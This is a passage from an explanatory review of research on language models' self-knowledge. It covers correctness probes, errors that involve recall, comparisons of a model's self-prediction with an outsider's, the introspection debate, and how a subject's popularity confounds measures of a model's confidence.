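Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions without being told that they could. These questions scored lower than the ones the model tried to answer and got wrong, so the direction may reflect confidence. But the researchers had marked "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the probe, which would lower these scores anyway.

The probe also gave high scores to some questions about well-known people that the model answered wrong. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among those the model got wrong. The highest-scoring questions it got right were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe would produce this pattern if it responded to how much the model has stored about a person, rather than to whether the model has the particular date right.

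### From the question to the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained probes on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at every layer and token from the end of the question to the end of the answer, without restricting the answer's length. The probes predicted correctness well at the end of the question, less well as the model began to write, and best at the words that contain the actual answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

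| Questions | Mistral, end of question | Mistral, answer words | Llama, end of question | Llama, answer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

On trivia, most of the information a probe can find is present before the model writes anything. On mathematics, the probe's AUROC is 0.20 higher for Mistral and 0.23 higher for Llama after the model has answered, perhaps because the question alone doesn't determine whether a calculation will go wrong.

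Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but a simple score based on the model's output, the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens, did about as well on most pairs. The probes did clearly better only between similar tasks, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles, so the results are weak evidence for one general signal of truth. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. The trivia direction worked on cities and failed on GSM8K, which fits this view.

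A probe can also pick right answers that a model seldom gives. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated most likely correct. Suppose 20 of the 30 answers name New Haven as the capital of Connecticut and four name Hartford. A good probe would pick Hartford even though a majority vote would pick New Haven. On questions like this, where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer, accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points.

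Part of that gain follows from how they grouped the questions. A majority vote is always wrong on questions where most of the answers are the same wrong one, so even a mediocre probe will do better there. But accuracy also rose over whole sets of questions, which supports the claim that a model's activity can favour a right answer even when the model usually writes a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues later measured the same phenomenon more formally. In both studies the probe judged a particular answer, so the results can't show that a probe at the end of the question, before there is an answer to judge, distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

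### Recall or truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a wrong answer can come from the same process as a correct one. For example, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago, where he lived and worked for years, and answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" when asked where he was born. Because the model is recalling a strong association, as it does when it answers correctly, a probe that detects recall will give the mistake a high score.

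To test this, they separated errors that involve recall from errors that don't. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a person, with 12,293 questions in all. Then they blocked the model's attention to the name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how much its predictions for the next token changed. Where $P$ is the distribution before blocking, $Q$ the one after, and $M$ the average of the two, the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

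$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

If a model knows nothing about a person, it may guess a common name for the father, and it would make much the same guess without seeing the person's name. The divergence between its predictions with and without the name is then close to zero. If the answer depends on the name, blocking it changes the predictions a lot. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as the cutoff, and classed wrong answers above it as errors with recall and other wrong answers as errors without recall. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors with recall and 7,381 errors without.

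They then trained separate predictors to tell correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Predictor | Correct answers against errors without recall | Correct answers against errors with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
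| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method was good at detecting errors without recall and much worse at detecting errors with recall. Mistral showed the same pattern, with the probe on the last token scoring 0.92 for errors without recall and 0.63 for errors with recall.

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as having recall when they depended on the name as much as a typical correct answer does, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. The researchers acknowledge this for attention and point to other similarities they did not select for. By a late layer of Llama, for example, the last-token activity had become about equally varied for correct answers and errors with recall (an average cosine similarity of about 0.2), while errors without recall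 stayed more alike (about 0.5). This evidence isn't fully independent of the sorting, because activity at the last token depends on what attention has brought there from the name.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to act on the difference. They trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to errors without recall and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that led to errors without recall, but only 28% of those that led to errors with recall, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it would have answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to errors with recall, it refused only 33% of new ones.

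Orgad and colleagues' results on trivia support the same conclusion. They trained probes on the activity from a model's greedy answer to predict the distribution of 30 sampled answers. The probes detected questions to which the model gave many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

A high overall AUROC can hide this weakness, because it is an average over the two kinds of error. If a share $r$ of the errors involve recall, and a probe has an AUROC of $A_{\text{recall}}$ against those and $A_{\text{none}}$ against the others, then

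$$\text{AUROC} = r\,A_{\text{recall}} + (1 - r)\,A_{\text{none}}$$

Errors with recall made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 against them and 0.93 against the other errors would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. Errors with recall made up about 29% of the errors about the people with the most Wikipedia views, who are probably also the people that users ask about most.

So a high score from a question-only probe is good evidence that the model has retrieved something about the subject, but weaker evidence that what it retrieved is right. The result for correctness, 0.69, is clearly better than guessing, but it comes from two small models and four kinds of fact, and it may partly reflect which kinds of question the models tend to get right.

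## Comparing a model's self-prediction with an outsider's

A probe can predict a model's success from information that is also available outside the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text predictor, which used only the wording of a question and the model's past results, did better than the probe on trivia. Researchers have therefore compared models' predictions about themselves with those of outsiders, usually other language models. The model and the outsider learn from the same record of the model's successes and failures, then predict whether the model will get a new question right. If the outsider does as well, the model's self-predictions need not depend on information that only it has.

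One such contest isn't enough, because the better predictor may just be the more capable system. A strong model might predict a weak model's results better than the weak model does, even if the weak model has some information that the strong one lacks. Crossing the two models deals with this. Each model predicts its own results and the other's, and the self-advantage is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})\bigr]$$

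where $S_{XY}$ is the AUROC of model $X$ when it predicts the results of model $Y$. If A is 0.05 better than B at predicting anything, that adds 0.05 to both $S_{AA}$ and $S_{AB}$ and cancels out. It also cancels out if one model's results are easier to predict than the other's.

### Two models that read different texts

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by another model, using two 12-billion-parameter base models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The researchers then used each model's own results on trivia questions to train it to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. The two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the informative ones were the 650 test questions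 that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

| Trivia questions | Average estimate by A | Average estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) estimates to the questions only it could answer than to those only the other model could answer. If P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for any model, both models would have rated the same group higher. So P(IK) partly reflects the particular model, but the gaps between the two groups are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B.

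This doesn't yet show that the models consult themselves. Each one had learned from its own results, so A might have learned that it does well on geography, and anyone with A's results could learn the same. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's results. These are the AUROCs, with Brier scores in brackets:

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
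| Starting from A | 0.8633 (0.1491) | 0.8460 (0.1582) |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 (0.1497) | 0.8717 (0.1443) |

Model B predicted its own results better than model A predicted them, but the two were equally good at predicting A's results. Kadavath and colleagues called this mixed but encouraging, and they found a similar pattern on the questions where the two models differed. The self-advantage was 0.013. We would expect these results if each model were slightly better at predicting itself and B were also slightly better at the task in general, but with only two models, they could easily be an accident of training.

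### Qwen and Llama predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* tests how well two much larger post-trained models from different companies, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, predict their own and each other's correctness. Each model wrote out answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with access to the correct answers marked them. The researchers then used LoRA to train each model to predict whether an answer was right, using roughly 10,000 marked answers from either itself or the other model. They trained one version with the answer in the prompt and another with the question alone, which makes the second version's estimate a P(IK). They tested the predictions on about 3,500 other questions.

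| Predictor | Whose results | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen was a much better judge of Llama's answers than Llama was. Qwen is more accurate on this material, with 83.5% of its own answers correct against Llama's 78.3%, so it can recognise mistakes that Llama can't. The self-advantage here is −0.017.

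Hiding the answers removes most of the benefit of knowing them. In the paper's headline comparison for this case, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are of little use because always predicting that Llama would be right would have scored about 78%. The AUROCs are more informative and show a self-advantage of 0.013, the same as in 2022. With this many test questions, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.02, so the advantage may be noise. Two pairs of smaller models had self-advantages of 0.009 (Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.005 (Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B).

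Training might have damaged whatever self-knowledge the models started with, so the researchers also compared five small models without training them. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of each of the five. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 for the other four but only 0.794 for itself. Gemma 3 4B was worse at predicting itself (0.587) than at predicting any of the others.

The paper's stronger argument comes from pooling the records of several models. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on the marked answers of eight models, it judged its own answers better (an AUROC of 0.867) than when it had trained on its own record alone (0.835). It also judged the answers of Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model that was not among the eight, better than a version trained on Phi-3 mini's record did (0.876 against 0.853). This suggests that a predictor doesn't mostly learn facts about one particular model, since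 other models' records would then be little help. However, the pooled version had eight times as much training material and could see the answers in these tests, so part of the gain comes from getting better at marking answers in general.

### What the question gives away

Outsiders can predict a model's performance well because a question contains many clues to how the model will do on it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish question-side information, such as the topic and format, from model-side information, such as whether this model has stored the fact. They count a prediction as self-awareness only if it uses model-side information, and they argue that much of the reported success of probes comes from question-side information.

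The topic of a question is the most obvious clue to whether a model will answer it correctly. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 20% of opera questions, and a test has equal numbers of both. A predictor that only recognises the topic would have an AUROC of 0.85, although it couldn't tell any two opera questions apart. Seo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's success rate on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, tended towards either 0 or 1 depending on the topic, so a probe trained on ParaRel could do very well by learning which topics the model does well on.

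The format of a question is also a clue. Guessing gets at least half of two-option questions right and almost no open ones, so a predictor can score well on a mixed test by recognising which kind it has. Faulty answer keys are another clue. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn from such cases to expect failure on questions about people's professions.

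Seo and colleagues make a related objection to SelfAware, an earlier test of self-knowledge in which models separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. One of its unanswerable questions is whether the model likes going to the mountains. That question has no factual answer, however much a model knows about mountains, so a model needs only reading comprehension, not self-knowledge, to recognise that it is unanswerable.

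Since nobody can list every such clue by hand, they propose to estimate the total effect and subtract it:

$$\text{score}(\text{model side}) \approx \text{score}(\text{both}) - \text{score}(\text{question side})$$

They report that existing methods depend heavily on the question side, and that methods which do so fail on unfamiliar subjects.

However, the subtraction can understate a model's self-knowledge, because the two kinds of information overlap. If a model is good at geography, the topic of a geography question and the model's success in recalling the fact will usually both predict a correct answer. Suppose a predictor scores 0.80 using only information from the question, 0.82 using only information from the model, and 0.85 using both. The subtraction attributes only 0.05 to the information from the model, although it is the better predictor. A small remainder therefore shows that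 self-knowledge adds little to what can be predicted from the question, not that the model has little self-knowledge.

### Questions that divide the models

Ashuach and colleagues argue that overlap in which questions models get right also explains why a model's self-predictions and an outsider's keep turning out equally accurate. Suppose a probe on model B's activity predicts perfectly whether B will answer correctly, but that activity contains no information specific to model A. If A and B are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, the probe will predict A's results with 80% accuracy. It appears to have information about A only because the two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions.

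To test this, they trained linear probes on the activity at the last token of a question, at every fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict its own results and those of the other two. They also trained probes on an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions. Of the question sets, TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual recall, and HotpotQA's questions combine several facts. MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems, for which the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working.

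On the full question sets, Llama and Qwen showed no advantage for probes on a model's own activity over probes on another model's activity. For Gemma, probes on its own activity did slightly better on factual questions, by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's activity was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma may simply represent questions in a more useful way.

The models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The outsider's result on these questions is always the opposite of the target's, so a probe retrained on them could learn to detect whether the outsider succeeded and predict the reverse for the target.

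The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe on the model's own activity than for the best probe on another model's activity, averaged over layers. This version of the test includes a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an outsider.

| Model | All TriviaQA | Divided TriviaQA | Divided HotpotQA | Divided Mintaka | Divided MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
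| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

On nearly all the factual questions that divided the models, a model's own activity is a better guide than an outsider's to whether it knows the answer. In the main analysis, which used only the three smaller models, this advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. Two of the nine, both on Mintaka, lost significance when Qwen3 32B was added as an outsider.

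Ashuach and colleagues describe the size of the advantage as about 5%. This is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the best outsider and a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the share is 6.8% and the advantage is 0.034. These imply that, on the questions that separate the models, the outsider has an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own probe has 0.53. These figures are averages over layers, including early ones that contain almost no signal. At the best layer, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.081 for Gemma, 0.030 for Llama, 0.039 for Qwen2.5 and 0.012 for Qwen3 32B.

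Ashuach and colleagues argue that question difficulty doesn't explain the advantage of a model's own probe on the divided questions. Harder questions should hurt both probes equally, but the outsider's probe got much worse while the model's own kept its lead. This argument is incomplete because the test handicaps the outsider. If a probe on B's activity has learned to detect B's success, it will be wrong about A exactly where the two models differ. That handicap exists only if B's activity contains information about B's own success, so the result still implies that some model has private information. But the handicap also means that the advantage on divided questions exaggerates what a user would gain overall. On the full sets, a probe on another model's activity was about as good as one on the model's own.

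Models showed no advantage over outsiders in predicting their own success on mathematics. The outsiders were slightly better on the MATH questions that divided the models and clearly better at most layers on GSM1K, although each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can represent. Timing may also matter, because their probes read the activity before the model has written any working, and Orgad and colleagues' probes predicted success on mathematics much better after the model had answered. A model's success may depend on slips it hasn't made yet, in which case its activity at the end of the question would hold no private information about whether it will succeed.

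The advantage on factual questions is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and grows from there, as one would expect if it reflected what the model had recalled by that point. But much of the probes' success didn't depend on the exact question. When the researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from a question, probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance score on factual questions, which suggests that familiarity with the subject matters a great deal.

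### The dispute over introspection

Researchers use the same comparison to test whether models can introspect, meaning whether they can learn about their own states in a way that others can't. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known positive result. The researchers trained one model to predict its own choices in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own choices better than the second model did. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple tasks and did not consistently carry over to unfamiliar ones.

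Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that the definition of introspection should include the comparison with an outsider. They propose that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else has used on them, and correctly concludes that they have a fever. The conclusion is about the person's own body, but it doesn't count as introspection because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

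The condition about computation matters for factual questions. An outsider can estimate a model's ground-truth P(IK) very well by sampling 30 of its answers and grading them, but this takes far more computation than a single P(IK) prediction, so it doesn't count against the model. A fairer comparison is with another model of the same size that reads the question once.

Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature. The models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then said whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. They did no better than guessing, and were no more accurate on their own sentences than on another model's.

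This is weaker evidence about factual knowledge than it looks. The temperature is applied to a model's scores after the network has computed them, so it can affect the network only through the words the model has already written. Facts, by contrast, are stored in the network, and recalling one changes the activity that a probe can read.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires not only privileged access but also that the model represent its own states as such, for example by representing that it reached an answer by guessing. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activity passed a certain size could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about itself. They also point out that Binder and colleagues' result is compatible with a model simulating its own computation, which would give it privileged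 access but not this kind of self-representation.

Singh and colleagues then reexamined earlier positive results. In one type of experiment, researchers calculate a label from a model's activity as it reads a sentence, then give the model a list of labeled examples and have it predict the labels for new sentences. They found that a simple classifier did as well as the model using only the raw vectors for the input words, before the model had processed them. When they trained the direction that defines the labels on scrambled data, so that the labels no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

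Singh and colleagues also extended the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. They added a condition in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the models had a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. The models may be detecting only that something is unusual.

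Supporters of the positive results can reply that they never claimed more than a functional ability, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally. Singh and colleagues also say their results show only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. They mention another view of self-knowledge, in which people learn about themselves by the same kinds of inference they use on others. Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing is close to that view, and a model's P(IK) could meet its standard without any special mechanism for self-inspection.

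### A test on prompt edits

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) compared models' self-predictions with an outsider's across a wide range of ordinary behaviour. The researchers had an AI agent find odd behaviour in a model and edit the prompt to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour.

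To test for privileged access, researchers trained two versions each of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, one on 23,944 examples about itself and one on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four versions predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target models and saw only the transcript.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found privileged access with the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a hint planted in the prompt were removed. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. One possibility is that the effect is fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in the hint setting with a different pair of models. Another is that both models first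 have to learn how the target generally behaves, and private information helps only after that. They would learn this quickly on a narrow task, but 24,000 examples may not be enough on a varied one.

Training also changes the model, so a model trained to predict itself is partly predicting an earlier version. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen3 8B close to its original behaviour, but its predictions didn't improve.

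Other work on predicting behaviour has found mixed results. *Strangers to Themselves* compares models' predictions of their own rates of behaviour with measured rates. When the models read a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measurements. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

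*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations of particular answers. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour, then replaced that explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering and so, unlike reasoning models, had no chain of reasoning of their own to draw on. It might still come from habit, since a model that favours a certain kind of argument will tend to use it both to explain one answer and to answer the next question.

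These tests are only indirectly about knowing facts. A model may have to read an edited prompt before anything in its activity determines whether the edit will change its behaviour. By the end of a question, though, its activity may already determine whether it can recall a date, so factual recall is a more promising place to look for private information.

### Does a tie rule out self-knowledge?

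On the sceptical view, P(IK) is a judgment of how hard the question is, perhaps adjusted for the model's weak subjects. This explains why an outsider does as well on most question sets, and why records from other models help. It is less able to explain the divided factual questions, because Ashuach and colleagues trained the outsider's probes on the target's own results, which gave the outsider the same chance to learn the target's weak subjects. It also can't easily explain the gains from Fu and colleagues' judgment training, where the questions stayed the same while the model's knowledge changed.

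A sceptic could object that these effects are small or come from special training. The disagreement test also does not establish what the private information is. A model may have been trained on more text containing a particular name than other models were, and its internal activity may reflect that without containing any estimate of whether it will answer correctly.

A model and an outsider can predict the model's results equally well while using different information. Suppose each predicts correctly on 75 of 100 questions. If they go wrong on the same 25, the model's estimate may add nothing to the outsider's. If they go wrong on different questions, each has information that the other lacks, and a predictor that used both could do better than either. Researchers can test this by adding the model's estimate to the outsider's and checking whether the predictions improve. Total scores can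 hide such differences. Nelson and colleagues' students, for example, predicted less accurately than the difficulty table overall but more accurately among equally hard questions.

An outsider that matches a model at predicting which of the model's answers are right has usually learned from thousands of the model's graded answers. Its success shows that the model's results follow patterns that others can learn, but the model could still have its own way of knowing when it is right. Similarly, a doctor with a patient's complete medical record may predict migraines as well as the patient does, even if the patient can feel them coming.

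For a system that must decide when to answer, having a stronger model check the answers, if one is available, is likely to help more than anything the weaker model knows about itself. Using Qwen instead of Llama to judge Llama's answers raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.875. The private advantage that Ashuach and colleagues measured was at most 0.034 when averaged over layers, and only on the questions that divided the models.

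## Familiar names and popular topics: correlations and interventions

A model's small private advantage in judging whether it can answer factual questions may reflect only that it has read certain names more often than other models have. On this view, a model that seems to judge whether it knows an answer is responding to how often it has seen the name. Similarly, familiar words in a question can raise people's feeling of knowing the answer without improving their recall.

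A subject's popularity, a model's familiarity with its name, and the model's knowledge of a particular fact about it usually go together, so researchers have to separate them to test this view. Popularity is a public fact that researchers often estimate from visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, while familiarity depends on how often the name appeared in the model's training text.

### How well popularity predicts accuracy

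*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects from the famous to the obscure. The researchers made the questions from 16 kinds of facts in the public database Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They recorded each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-3.

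For almost every kind of fact, models were more accurate on questions about popular subjects. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. Increasing model size mostly improved accuracy on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

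Questions about countries were an exception, with high accuracy at every level of popularity. A model can often guess the country from the spelling of a name, so it can be right about a place it has never read about.

The researchers also built a system that searched Wikipedia only when a subject's page views fell below a cutoff. It improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. A system could also use P(IK) to decide when to search, but this one used no information from inside the model, so a search rule can be useful without being evidence of self-knowledge.

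Popularity doesn't affect all newer models in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted subjects into three groups by how many statements Wikidata has about them, and sampled 200 subjects from each group. It reports precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that the model produces.

| Model | Precision: low, middle, high popularity | Recall: low, middle, high popularity |
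|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 produced more of the facts about popular subjects, but 38% of its claims about them were wrong, compared with 31% for the least popular subjects. If its confidence had risen with familiarity, it would have been most confident about the subjects where the largest share of its claims was wrong. The difference is small for 200 subjects per group, and it may only mean that GPT-5.4 attempts more difficult details when it has more to say.

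### Hard for models, but not for people

Models and people don't always find the same questions hard. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) collected 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app that records how often its players answer correctly. They sorted the questions by whether the answer had its own Wikipedia article, only a redirect to another article, or no entry. They tested GPT-4o and two models trained extensively on Japanese text, Sarashina2 and Swallow.

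| Correct answers | Own article | Redirect only | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% |
| Sarashina2 70B | 93.8% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Swallow 70B | 91.7% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o, first quarter of the question | 47.0% | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| People | 41.9% | 41.1% | 40.5% |

When the answer had no Wikipedia entry, the models lost 9 to 21 points and human players lost 1.4. The overall levels aren't comparable, because the players could buzz in before they had read the whole question.

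Models learn a lot from Wikipedia, which may explain the gap, but Sugiura and colleagues point out that answers with a Wikipedia entry also tend to be more common words. Marking also accounts for some of the gap. Answers without an entry have more alternative spellings, and GPT-4o's gap was 27 points under exact matching but 9 under a more lenient marker. If that marker, itself based on GPT-4o, missed some valid spellings, then 9 points is still an overestimate.

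The models in the study weren't asked how confident they were, but the results point to a danger for self-assessment. A model that judged a question by how hard people find it would overlook the effect of the missing entry, though it might detect that effect if it relied on its own familiarity with the subject.

### Why popularity confounds tests of self-knowledge

If a name appears often in training text, a model has more chances to learn facts about it, and it also tends to give higher probabilities to answers that involve it. Popularity can therefore make a confidence score correlate with accuracy even if the score contains no information about the particular answer. A partial correlation removes the part that a third quantity explains. For confidence $c$, accuracy $a$ and popularity $p$,

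$$r_{ca\cdot p} = \frac{r_{ca} - r_{cp}\,r_{ap}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cp}^2)(1 - r_{ap}^2)}}$$

Suppose popularity has a correlation of 0.7 with confidence and 0.6 with accuracy. If confidence and accuracy have a correlation of 0.42, their partial correlation controlling for popularity is zero, because $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. If their correlation is 0.60, the partial correlation is about 0.32.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) applied a rank-based version of this method to questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured the model's confidence as the average probability of its answer's tokens, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer. Their most useful comparison covers only wrong answers, because knowing the right answer can't explain a model's confidence in a wrong one.

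GPT-3.5 was more confident in wrong answers that often appeared alongside the subject, with partial correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For example, it might confidently name a film's producer as its director. The effect did not shrink with size in three Qwen2.5 models. For films, the partial correlation was 0.20 at 7 billion parameters and 0.23 at 32 billion. The effect nearly disappeared for basketball players, whose names rarely appear in the same article as a city.

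Ni and colleagues also found that 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right ones. When asked about birthplaces, the model kept naming the same few cities. But when it named the wrong film director, that director was typically less popular than the right one, so models don't simply fall back on famous names. When the researchers added popularity measures to the confidence estimate, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 across their six models, and calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

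Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects. A judge model counted a subject as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that the question didn't reveal. The choice of subject explained 56% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model explained 9%. A model could therefore often predict whether it would recognise a subject just by estimating how well known the subject is.

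Li and Shi conclude that models do roughly this when asked which subjects they recognise. The models' reports followed how widely known a subject was in general rather than what the particular model could recall. This is a stronger objection to self-knowledge than the familiarity explanation, because familiarity at least depends on what the particular model has read.

### Finding features for known and unknown names

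To see whether a model uses familiarity when it answers or declines, researchers have looked for a familiarity signal inside models and changed it. They often search for such signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break an activation vector into simpler parts.

An activation vector mixes many kinds of information. At the end of a name, it may reflect that the text is in English, that the name belongs to a person and that the person plays basketball. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, usually called features, and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them:

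$$a = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and each number in $a$ is the strength of one feature. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it is below that feature's threshold. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_0$$

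where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lVert a\rVert_0$ counts the features with non-zero strength. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. With few features active at a time, a researcher can often work out what one of them responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers then search among them for one that matches their question.

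In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used existing autoencoders for the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models to look for features that respond to known and unknown names.

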